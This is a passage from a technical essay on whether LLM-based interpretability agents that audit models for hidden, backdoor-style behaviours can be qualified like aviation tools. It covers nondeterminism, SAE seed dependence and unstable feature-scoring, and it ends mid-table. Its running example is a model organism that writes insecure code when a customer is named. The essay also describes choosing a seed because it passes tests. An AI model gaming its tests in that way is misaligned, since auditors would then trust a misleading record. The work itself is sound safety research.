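- A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31.
- A misconfiguration of servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted output. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days, and Sonnet 4 for just over a week.
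- A hidden compiler bug disrupted the selection of likely next words and affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

At the time, Anthropic told developers in its documentation that models with the same snapshot date were identical on all platforms and did not change. That may have been true of the weights throughout, but Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the symptoms differed between them. Two auditors who recorded the same model name could therefore have got different results.

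An agent that makes many requests is more likely to encounter such faults than someone who asks a single question. If the routing error had affected requests independently, an investigation in which the agent made ten requests during the worst hour would have had an 83% chance of at least one being affected. However, one poor response would not necessarily change the verdict.

This is a problem for qualification because the FAA's 2017 circular calls for an analysis of changes to a tool's operational environment, and an auditor cannot analyse a change that nobody has announced. The auditor can run the agent on a few model organisms before and after each audit, which would probably reveal a severe and constant fault. An intermittent fault could easily go undetected, and Anthropic found the 2025 reports confusing because they did not point to a single cause.

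Providers eventually retire even stable hosted models. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may withdraw a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice. OpenAI can also give less notice if safety or compliance requires it. Its GPT-5 snapshot from August 7, 2025 shuts down on December 11, 2026.

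Haklay and colleagues built an interpretability agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic retired the model's August 5, 2025 snapshot exactly a year later, so anyone who wants to repeat the work through Anthropic's own interface must use a different model. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models available again, but an auditor cannot rerun a test on archived weights without access to them. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its shutdown date, and such a contract could also keep the serving software unchanged if the provider agreed.

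The claim that language-model tools have no fixed version is therefore false for an agent whose user holds the weights, but largely true for one that depends on a provider's standard service.

### Parts trained anew for each subject model

The agent's weights alone do not define a fixed version, because some interpretability tools include parts that developers have to train for each subject model. The best-known example is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. At each layer, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, called activations. An SAE has an encoder, which splits these activations into features, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from the features. Only a few features are active at a time, and ideally each stands for something recognisable, such as percentages or legal citations. The full set of features is called the SAE's dictionary. In the running example,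 the agent might look up which features become active when a prompt names the customer.

Training an SAE starts from random numbers that depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They then matched the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize the total cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for two features that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder paired it with the same feature, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

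The two dictionaries shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% of their 131,000 features for the larger Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained with different seeds on the small model, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, so a single training run probably misses features that a person would recognise.

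Later work makes this look less alarming, though it does not remove the problem. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the older model GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They took one SAE as the reference and counted in how many of the other 95 each of its features had a close match. If feature *i* reappears in X*ᵢ* of the N other SAEs, its estimated probability of reappearing is

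p*ᵢ* = X*ᵢ* / N.

The average was about 0.75. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in no more than 5% of them. These figures are higher than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the model was different, the dictionaries were smaller, and a match required similarity only in the decoder.

The unstable features also contributed less to the SAE's reconstructions. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active, and the reconstructions still degraded far less. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activations from one seed to the next, but each SAE seemed to divide that region into different features. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

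A small average effect is only partly reassuring when searching for hidden behaviours. The unstable features tended to respond to rare surface patterns such as fragments of words, and a trigger such as a customer's name is also a rare surface pattern. A feature that hardly matters in ordinary text could therefore be the one that reveals the trigger. An agent that examines features one at a time might find that feature with one seed and miss it with another, although nobody tested this in these studies.

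Several things reduce the dependence on the seed:

- **A very small dictionary.** In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), researchers trained an SAE with only 15 features five times and matched 93.3% of them on average. So few features can sort a model's reasoning into broad types but would hardly isolate one customer.
- **More training.** In the main GPT-2 experiment, the unstable share fell at first but levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens (words or word fragments).
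- **A different type of SAE.** An older design had almost no unstable features on GPT-2 but reconstructed the activations less accurately. The researchers behind *Aligned Training* (2026) report greater stability from a change to the training method.
- **Pooling.** Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from the features that recurred most often across runs, and it reconstructed activations about as well as a standard one. A developer who did this would have to check that it had not discarded the rare features an audit needs.

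Fixing the SAE's seed is the easiest option, and it helps someone who needs to rebuild a lost dictionary for the same subject model, but it provides no evidence about whether the features are real. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) makes this point about a type of SAE with a reputation for stability. It reports that the compared runs had shared a starting point, so their agreement could not show that training leads to the same features from different starts.

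Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, give a reason not to accept new dictionaries on the basis of standard quality scores. They compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With a tenth of the data, an SAE for Gemma-2-2B reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 29% of its features strictly matched features in the reference. A regression test that measured only reconstruction would have passed this dictionary, even though most of its features were different.

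The developer therefore has to decide whether the dictionary is part of the tool. If it is, every new subject model creates a new version of the tool that must be qualified. If the tool includes only the method for training the dictionary, its version stays fixed, and the seed becomes another source of variation that the tests must cover. Qualifying the method seems more workable. The developer would train dictionaries with several seeds for each model organism and count how often the agent's verdict changed. Before a real audit, they could plant a known behaviour in a copy of the new subject model and check that the agent finds it with the new dictionary.

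### The cost of standing still

Freezing an agent means the evidence for it still applies, but it also preserves the agent's weaknesses. When Anthropic investigated the bug that deleted its coding agent's reasoning, it asked two models to review the faulty code. Given enough of the surrounding code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. An organisation that had qualified and frozen a reviewer built on Opus 4.6 would have kept the model that missed the bug. This is only one bug, but better models are the main reason to update an interpretability agent.

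A frozen agent may also in effect lose its qualification when the models it inspects change. One of the FAA's conditions for reusing data from an earlier project was that the inputs be of an equivalent range and type. The inputs to an interpretability agent are subject models, which change quickly. Anthropic's list of active models includes Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and the spacing of their earliest retirement dates suggests that a new version arrived every two or three months. Good performance on model organisms built from Fable 5 does not show that an agent can inspect a successor that hides its reasoning better. The developer therefore needs new organisms for each new version of the subject model, whether or not the agent changes.

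Updating also reduces the time a tool is in qualified use. If requalification takes three months and a hosted model is available for twelve, the agent is in qualified use for at most nine months. An auditor who waits for a 60-day retirement notice before starting the replacement would spend about a month without a qualified tool. Following NASA's advice to plan for retirement and make models easy to swap would shorten this gap, as would automated tests. Because the model organisms are test cases and not part of the tool, the developer can reuse them for the next agent as long as they stay unpublished and still resemble the models under inspection.

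Developers can also keep the qualified agent in service and run its successor alongside it without claiming credit for the successor's results. This works while the two agree. But if the old agent finds no problems and the new one reports insecure code, the developer would struggle to justify releasing the model on the grounds that only the old agent is qualified.

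## Sampling, computer arithmetic and pinned seeds

Even a frozen agent can give two different reports on the same subject model. A pinned seed removes the variation from random sampling, but not the variation from rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

### How a model draws a token

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it calculates a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score z*ᵢ*, its probability is

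p*ᵢ* = exp(z*ᵢ* / T) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(z*ⱼ* / T),

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the tokens with the highest scores.

Suppose the interpretability agent has written "The code for this customer is" and only three tokens have a realistic chance of coming next: "insecure" with a score of 2, "normal" with 1 and "unusual" with 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5, "insecure" rises to 87%. The software chooses a token by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.665 gives "insecure", one between 0.665 and 0.910 gives "normal", and anything higher gives "unusual". If the number is 0.7, the agent calls the code normal and may go on to write a clean verdict.

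A formula generates the random numbers in a fixed sequence from a starting value, the seed. Reusing the seed gives the same sequence, and therefore the same tokens, provided the probabilities are also the same. A server that handles many requests at once has to keep their sequences separate. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a server that ties the random numbers to the request, so a request gets the same numbers even if it changes position when another user's request finishes.

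At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. This involves no random draw, so the seed has no effect, but the output can still vary because the scores can change slightly between runs. If "insecure" and "normal" have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order. At a higher temperature, such a change can also alter the output even when the seed is pinned. For example, a random number of 0.6649 gives "insecure" when the boundary is at 0.665, but "normal" if the boundary moves to 0.6648.

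### Why the scores change

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Because rounding happens after every addition, the order of the additions can change the total. An example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, uses 1e20, a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

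- **(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0.** The computer keeps about 16 digits, so adding 0.1 to 1e20 leaves 1e20 unchanged. Subtracting 1e20 then gives 0.
- **0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1.** The large numbers cancel first, and the 0.1 survives.

Language models often run in bfloat16, a format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 4 and 8, the values it can represent are 1/32 apart, so a result of 5.01 rounds to 5. If two tokens each have a 50% probability, raising one token's score by 1/32 changes the split to about 50.8% and 49.2%. This hardly affects a random draw, but greedy decoding will always choose the token with the higher score.

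Each score depends on many long sums, which a graphics processor (GPU) calculates with small programs called kernels. A kernel may split one sum into parts to use the whole chip. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a sum of four numbers. If a request runs alone, the kernel uses two parts of the chip and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests run together, each part of the chip is already in use, so the kernel adds a, b, c and d in sequence. The two totals are mathematically equal but may differ after rounding.

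Thinking Machines Lab argues that the variation in running language models comes from changes in the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together, whose size depends on how busy the server is. It argues that the common explanation, the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel cores finish their work, is mostly wrong. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave exactly the same result every time.

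A server can therefore be deterministic given all the requests it receives and still be non-deterministic for each user. The other users' requests are a hidden input, like the order of the table entries in the FAA's diagram tool.

Batch size is one of several hidden inputs. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vosti* that a server may also process a long prompt in pieces of different sizes, or reuse stored results from an earlier prompt that began with the same text. Different GPU models also add numbers in different ways. None of the resulting orders of addition is the correct one, so a supplier cannot fix the variation by finding the right one.

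### How far outputs diverge

Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference would be harmless under the correctness-based reading. When the company switched to kernels that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

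In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran each of 350 requests twice on Llama 3.1 8B, once alone and once on a server handling about six requests a second, and compared the first 512 tokens. The two outputs often matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, they usually matched at almost no positions, because the model bases each new token on everything it has already written.

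In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how changing the machine affects results, which tests reproducibility rather than repeatability. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on five mathematics and programming benchmarks, using greedy decoding. They tested each model in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. They also compared bfloat16 with FP32, a 32-bit format that rounds far less.

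The largest effect was on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In bfloat16, its accuracy on the 30 competition problems of AIME'24 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 configurations, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, neither varied. For the two models that did not write out long reasoning, the standard deviation of accuracy in bfloat16 was below 2 points.

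The 9-point figure is equivalent to only about three problems, since each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger benchmark, over 90% of the same model's answers diverged in bfloat16, but its accuracy varied by only about 1 point. So most of the differences either did not change the final answer or cancelled out in the average. For an audit, differences that cancel out are not reassuring, because a developer who releases one model depends on a single verdict, not on an average over 500.

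In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one configuration, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. The gap between the two words' logits changed by about 1/8, which is one step in bfloat16 for values between 16 and 32. Such near ties were common in reasoning models, whose long answers gave more chances for one to occur. The same is likely true of an interpretability agent that reasons at length before each experiment.

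Rounding matters less when the model samples at random. Yuan and colleagues also had the reasoning model answer each AIME'24 problem 16 times at temperature 0.7 and averaged the results. The average had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six configurations in bfloat16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 answers per problem, the figures were 0.4 and 0.7, so FP32 no longer gave the more stable results. Most of the remaining variation probably came from the random sampling.

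### Deterministic inference and its cost

Engineers can make inference, the process of running a trained model, deterministic in several ways. The simplest is to process one request at a time. Gond and colleagues note that this removes the variation but makes a busy server far slower. The slowdown may be acceptable for a single audit on the developer's own machine, though the developer would also have to start each run with an empty store of earlier results. However, the agent needs testing on many model organisms before the audit, and every test would be slower.

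Batch-invariant kernels, which Thinking Machines Lab used in its experiment, add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. They are slower because they cannot adapt to the amount of work. Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer batch-invariant modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's mode builds on Thinking Machines Lab's kernels.

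Two newer systems keep most of the fast kernels. CoRun, a server by Zhao and colleagues, processes each prompt alone. It then pads every batch with dummy entries to a fixed size, 256 in their tests, so the kernels always split the sums the same way. LLM-42, by Gond and colleagues, generates tokens at full speed and then recalculates them in groups of fixed size. If a token differs, the system keeps the recalculated token and discards everything after it. Only requests that need determinism go through this check.

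The table compares the costs. Throughput is the amount of text a server processes in a given time.

| Method | Test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, early version | 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens from Qwen3-8B | 42 seconds, against 26 in the normal mode | Thinking Machines Lab |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Eight workloads on Llama 3.1 8B | 24% to 36% less throughput | Gond and colleagues |
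| LLM-42 | 11 simultaneous requests, one of which needs determinism | 911 tokens a second, against 931 in the normal mode and 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode | Gond and colleagues |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Six workloads on three large models | Up to 74% less throughput | Zhao and colleagues |
| CoRun | The same workloads and models | 15% to 324% more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Zhao and colleagues |

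These costs are high for a company that serves millions of users but small compared with the other expenses of qualification. CoRun is also poorly suited to a single agent that sends one request at a time, because dummy entries then fill nearly the whole batch.

A mode with "deterministic" in its name may not be deterministic for a particular model. Qin and colleagues proposed a formal definition of determinism, which requires every run with the same model, configuration, prompt and random state to produce the same scores at each position, down to the last bit. This is close to strict determinism in the aviation sense. They tested such modes in vLLM and SGLang, with two versions of the attention software for each, by varying the batch, the division of the prompt and the reuse of stored results. They also checked whether a token got the same scores when the model generated it as when the model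 read it as part of a prompt.

On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations passed all 784 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, none did, and the number of exact matches ranged from 209 to 447. The test is severe because even a mismatch in the last bit counts as a failure, though it usually leaves the chosen token unchanged, and because the prompt lengths made mismatches likely. But strict determinism allows no exceptions, so a developer should test the exact model and software that the agent will use.

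Qin and colleagues also built an inference system, Vosti, and proved by machine that it meets their definition, assuming that the compiler and the GPU work as expected. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode in a simulated agent workload. An assessor is likely to value such a proof more than a long record of matching runs, but the proof covers only consistency. Qin and colleagues note that a system that scored every token zero would also meet the definition, like the code checker that reports "no violations" for every file.

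The guarantee also does not cover changes of hardware, which Zhao and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both exclude. Yuan and colleagues reduced the differences between machines with LayerCast, which stores most weights in bfloat16 but calculates in FP32. Fewer than 3.4% of answers then diverged. This is a large improvement, but a single divergent answer is enough to fail strict determinism.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, fixed the order of addition in the linear layers, which do most of the model's arithmetic. In seven test cases, these layers gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPU, while LayerCast never produced the same bits on all three. Their method also ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. It does not fix the order in other parts of the model, such as attention,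 so a developer replacing an old GPU would still have to test the whole agent.

### What hosted models let users set

Providers of hosted models differ in how much they let an auditor control the draw. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top_p and top_k. The last two limit the draw to the more likely tokens. Some values of these parameters cause an error, and the guide's list of baseline settings does not include a seed. The documentation of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many providers, gives a similar rule for Claude Fable 5.1.

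OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, ignores these settings for Claude Opus 4.7 instead of rejecting them. This is worse for an audit than an error would be, because the record could show a temperature of zero even though the model sampled as usual.

OpenAI has a seed setting but promises only "mostly deterministic" outputs. Each response includes a system fingerprint, an identifier that changes when OpenAI reconfigures its servers. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that responses can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match. According to a forum answer in *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, the seed works only through OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, not its newer one.

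OpenAI's reasoning models restrict temperature too. *Temperature in GPT-5 models* quotes an error message showing that GPT-5 accepts only the default value of 1. A user reports in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* that some later models accept other values if reasoning is off. OpenAI lets users turn reasoning off for GPT-6.1 Terra but not for GPT-6.1 Sol. An auditor who turned reasoning off to control the temperature would probably get a worse investigator.

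According to a reply to Ngyn_An in *Consistent Output Gemini, optimize parametter for reproducible*, Google offers a seed for Gemini only through its own software kit. None of these settings lets the user control the batch, so the objection that language-model tools lack reproducible behaviour is still largely correct for hosted models, though not for a developer who holds the weights and accepts the loss of speed.

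### From one token to a whole investigation

Small differences matter more for an agent than for a chatbot because the agent acts on what it has written. If each step has the same independent chance *d* of diverging from an earlier run, the probability that a run of *n* steps stays identical is

(1 − *d*)*ⁿ*.

If each step has a 1% chance of diverging, about 13% of 200-step runs (0.99²⁰⁰) would stay identical. The agent by Haklay and colleagues made about 14 tool calls per component, so it would reach 200 steps after examining about 14 components. For a single component, about 87% of runs would stay identical. To keep 95% of 200-step runs identical, the developer would have to reduce the chance of divergence to about 1 in 3,900 per step.

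The 13% refers only to identical runs. The share of runs with the same verdict can be much higher, because differently worded hypotheses can lead to the same experiment, and different experiments can reveal the same insecure code. Developers have to measure that share separately.

The scaffold and tools can add variation even if the language model is deterministic. Suppose the scaffold stops any experiment after 60 seconds. An activation-patching run that takes 58 seconds on an idle machine may take 62 on a busy one, and the agent then gets an error message instead of a measurement. If the agent starts three experiments at once and the scaffold passes on the results as they arrive, the order of the results in the prompt depends on which experiments finish first. The subject model is also a neural network running on a GPU, so rounding differences can change the measurements.

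Cooper and colleagues discovered by accident that the standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 includes the current date, so tests that ran past midnight gave the model different prompts. In the worst case, this hidden input caused 37.6% of prompts to produce divergent outputs, when none would have diverged otherwise. A tester who didn't know about the date could easily have attributed the divergence to the hardware.

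Ordinary engineering can remove most of this variation. The developer can fix the date, sort the results before the agent sees them, and limit experiments by the number of calculations rather than by time. They can also record every tool result and replay it in a later run. Replaying the results shows that the agent writes the same report from the same measurements, but not that the tools would produce those measurements again.

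### What a pinned seed proves

If a developer holds the weights, uses inference software that passes their tests, controls the tools and pins the seed, then the same subject model always results in the same report, word for word. The agent is then strictly deterministic, which shows that a language-model tool can be.

If a run can be repeated exactly, an assessor can rerun the investigation and confirm that nobody edited the report. If the agent misses a planted behaviour, the developer can replay the run and find the step where it went wrong. Regression tests also become much more sensitive, because any difference is unexpected after a change that should not affect the result, such as a repair to the log files. But if the repair changes the text that the model receives, the new run may differ for reasons unrelated to the repair.

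Pinning the seed adds much less to the evidence that the agent works. Suppose the agent finds the insecure code with 80% of all possible seeds, and the developer happens to pin one of these. The agent will then find the insecure code in this model every time, so ten successful reruns provide no more evidence than one. Pinning the seed does not make the agent better at investigating, so its chance of success on another subject model, where a different customer's name triggers the same behaviour, is still about 80%.

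Even with a pinned seed, a trivial change to the input can have the same effect as drawing new random numbers. An extra space in the prompt slightly changes the scores, and sooner or later one of the random numbers selects a different token. From then on, the same random numbers are applied to different probabilities, and they are no more likely to lead to the right verdict than any others. In metrology terms, pinning the seed makes the agent perfectly repeatable but does not change its reproducibility.

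At temperature zero there is no seed to pin, but a change in wording can still reverse a near tie between tokens, as the dates in the Llama prompts did.

A developer can also choose a seed because it passes the tests. If the agent fails one test out of 20, changing the seed and trying again may look like a legitimate fix, and after enough attempts some seed will probably pass all 20. The final tool would be strictly deterministic, but its perfect test record would be misleading. Chip designers also run layout software with several seeds and keep the best layout, which is harmless because a separate program checks the timing of the finished layout. There is usually no such check when an interpretability agent reports that it found no problems.

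A compiler shows what determinism normally contributes to testing. If it correctly translates a loop that runs 10 times, the same rule will probably handle a loop that runs 11 times, so the passed test is evidence about an input that nobody tested. Engineers can read the code to see which inputs follow the same path and choose tests for each path. The inference can fail, since an optimisation might apply only to loops above a certain length, but engineers can find that limit and test on both sides of it.

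A pinned agent offers no comparable path to inspect. If it finds the insecure code when the customer is called Miller, nobody can read its weights and conclude that it will also find it when the customer is called Moore. If it finds the insecure code with 95 of 100 seeds and under many customers' names, it will probably find it under a new name too, but that evidence comes from varying the seed and the input rather than pinning them. Yuan and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers running benchmarks sample at random many times, if they have the resources, and report the average with error bars.

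Developers can combine the two approaches by testing the agent with many seeds and pinning one only for the real audit. To prevent anyone from choosing a convenient seed, they could commit in advance to computing the seed from the checksum of the subject model's weights. Each new subject model would then get its own seed, and an assessor could still reproduce the report exactly.

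## How much the results of interpretability tools vary

Unless the developer controls the random sampling, the computer's arithmetic and the output of the tools, an interpretability agent may write a different report every time it runs. Many of the differences are harmless, so an assessor needs to know how often the finding itself changes, and why. Three questions need separate measurements:

- **Does the same run repeat?** This is a question of repeatability.
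- **Does a harmless change of prompt or scaffold alter the result?** This is a question of reproducibility.
- **Does the result depend on which data the tool sampled?** The agent studies a feature on ten example texts, though ten others would have served as well. This too is a question of reproducibility.

The most detailed evidence concerns the sampled data, and it comes from a tool much simpler than an agent.

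### How language models describe and score features

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to interpret one by one, so researchers use two language models. The explainer reads texts that activate a feature and writes a short description, such as "Diseases, infections, and medical conditions". The scorer gets only the description and some texts, and its answers show how well the description matches the feature's behaviour. A high score should mean that people can understand the feature.

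Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether the score depends on the feature or on incidental choices in this process. They used SAEs for two subject models, Pythia 160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. They calculated four scores:

- **Simulation.** The scorer predicts how strongly the feature will respond to the text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing.
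- **Detection.** The scorer sorts texts into those that activate the feature and those that do not. The score runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for guessing.
- **Fuzzing.** The scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. The scale is the same as for detection.
- **Purity.** The scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept. The score is high if the texts that activate the feature most strongly are also the ones that express the concept.

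They then varied four choices, one at a time:

- **The draw.** For each feature, they took the 100 texts that activated it most and picked ten at random. They did this five times.
- **The corpus.** They took the texts from the Pile (a mixed collection on which the SAEs were trained), C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia or computer code.
- **The explainer.** Either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions.
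- **The wording.** They had each description paraphrased three times and scored every version on the same texts.

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout.

### The intraclass correlation

To measure agreement, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of the total variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance).

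The within-feature variance is how much one feature's score changes with the draw, or with whatever else the researchers vary. In an invented example, three features score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on one draw. If they score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on a second draw, the ICC is 0.95. If they instead score 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, it is −0.33. A true share of variance cannot be negative, but the estimate can be when scores vary more within features than between them.

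Van der Ben and colleagues follow the convention that an ICC of at least 0.75 is good and one below 0.5 is poor. Each table cell lists the Pythia value first, then the Apertus value.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
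| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description hardly affected simulation and detection scores. Changing the ten example texts made all four scores unreliable, and simulation scores on one draw of examples did almost nothing to predict which features would score well on the next. Fuzzing scores had poor reliability in every comparison, even when only the wording changed.

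The ICCs for wording may be slightly too high, because Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and scored them. When GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases for Pythia instead, the ICC stayed at about 0.8 or above for simulation and detection but fell from 0.65 to 0.46 for purity.

The study did not rerun the scorer on identical input, so it did not measure repeatability directly. But the wording experiment called the scorer afresh for each paraphrase, so any randomness in the scorer would have lowered the ICC there too. The ICC stayed high for simulation and detection, which limits how random the scorer could be and means that its randomness cannot explain the sharp fall in ICC when the draw changed.

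The near-zero values for simulation still need some caution. On Pythia, the average simulation score across all features was 0.52 on one draw and −0.12 on another. If texts were drawn independently for each of the roughly 240 features, the average should barely change between draws. The five averages for Apertus also rose and fell in almost the same pattern as those for Pythia. The scores were therefore probably affected by something common to every feature in a draw, such as a random seed that picked the same positions in every feature's list of texts.

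A shift like this lowers the ICC even if the features keep their order, but it cannot account for the whole result. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives an ICC of about 0.56 if the features only moved up and down together. The actual value was about zero, so their order must also have changed.

### Stable averages and unstable rankings

In the invented example, the first draw and both versions of the second have the same average, 0.5. Somebody who compared only the averages would see no change, even in the version where the worst feature became the best, because the gains of some features cancel the losses of others.

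Detection scores showed the same pattern on a larger scale. On Pythia, their average stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 over the five draws, but the overlap reported by van der Ben and colleagues implies that the top-ten feature lists from two different draws shared fewer than one feature on average. When only the wording changed, the lists shared about nine. Part of the instability may arise because the score is coarse. Each feature's score is based on about 20 texts and, in the published examples, moves in steps of 0.05, which is about the standard deviation between features. Many features therefore probably tied or nearly tied for the top ten.

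This reshuffling matters little to a researcher who compares two SAEs by their average detection score, but an agent that inspects only the ten best-scoring features would see an almost entirely different set after a new draw. In the running example, the feature that responds to the customer's name could be on the first list and missing from the second.

Even comparing SAEs is risky with the other scores. Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs, and the choice of design accounted for at most 3% of the variance in scores, except for detection on Apertus, for which they give two figures, 11% and 15%. The corpus and the draw mattered far more, so a researcher who uses only one of each cannot safely credit a better score to a better design.

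Comparing the descriptions does not reveal the problem. One Pythia feature received nearly the same description on all five draws, roughly "algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", so an assessor who checked only the descriptions would have called the tool repeatable. The feature's detection score was also 0.65 each time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

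Van der Ben and colleagues caution that differences in scores between corpora may reflect real differences in how a feature behaves. A feature that responds to legal citations has little to respond to in computer code, so a lower score there can be accurate. For one Pythia feature, the explanation changed from products and services on the Pile to "disclosures, revelations, or directives" on Wikipedia, and the simulation score fell from 0.81 to 0.44. Another feature responded to bacteria and infections in ordinary text and to computer viruses in code, yet scored well on both, which suggests that it represents a broader concept of infection. The features with the best simulation scores on the Pile and C4 overlapped no more than expected by chance, but specialisation is a poor explanation for this because both corpora consist largely of general web text.

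The corpus also determines which features anyone can examine. Of the Pythia features in the experiment, 258 were active at least once on the Pile but only 215 on Wikipedia. This could be a serious problem in a search for hidden behaviours. If the customer's name never occurs in the sampled texts, the feature that responds to it may never become active, and the agent has nothing to describe. The developer can reduce this risk by choosing texts that resemble the subject model's future use, but may still leave out a hidden trigger because they do not know what it is.

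Van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the scoring on several random draws before interpreting the scores. They suggest treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the lists of best features overlap less than twice as much as chance predicts. Passing this check would not show that the descriptions are correct.

### The same agent, run again

Agents turn such measurements into findings, and a few studies have run an agent repeatedly on the same subject model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduced the test bed for one of these studies, a set of 720 small models, each with 2 billion parameters, trained to follow hidden decision rules, such as when to recommend buying a car described by ten facts. The paper's agent works in two fixed steps. GPT-5.1 sees ten of the subject model's decisions, along with the output of one interpretability tool, and writes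 down the rule it infers. GPT-4.1 then applies this rule to 90 further cases. The agent's accuracy is the share of the subject model's decisions in those cases that it predicts correctly.

Zhong and colleagues averaged accuracy over many models and found that the best interpretability tools added 3 to 5 percentage points when the subject models did not explain themselves honestly. This average does not show whether a second run on the same model would produce the same rule.

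Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, checked how much results vary between runs for two of the car-buying models. They gave the agent relevance patching, a tool that estimates how much each fact contributed to a decision, and ran the agent five times on each model. One model output "yes" for any car from 2010 or earlier. The agent found this rule in all five runs, in slightly different words, and scored 100% each time.

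The other model's rule combined fuel economy, interior and horsepower. The five runs went like this:

| Run | When the model says yes, according to the agent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cloth interior and a price up to $80,000, or leather and a price of $25,000 to $55,000 | 76% |
| 2 | Cloth interior and a price below $80,000, or leather, a price below $60,000 and under 30 miles per gallon | 87% |
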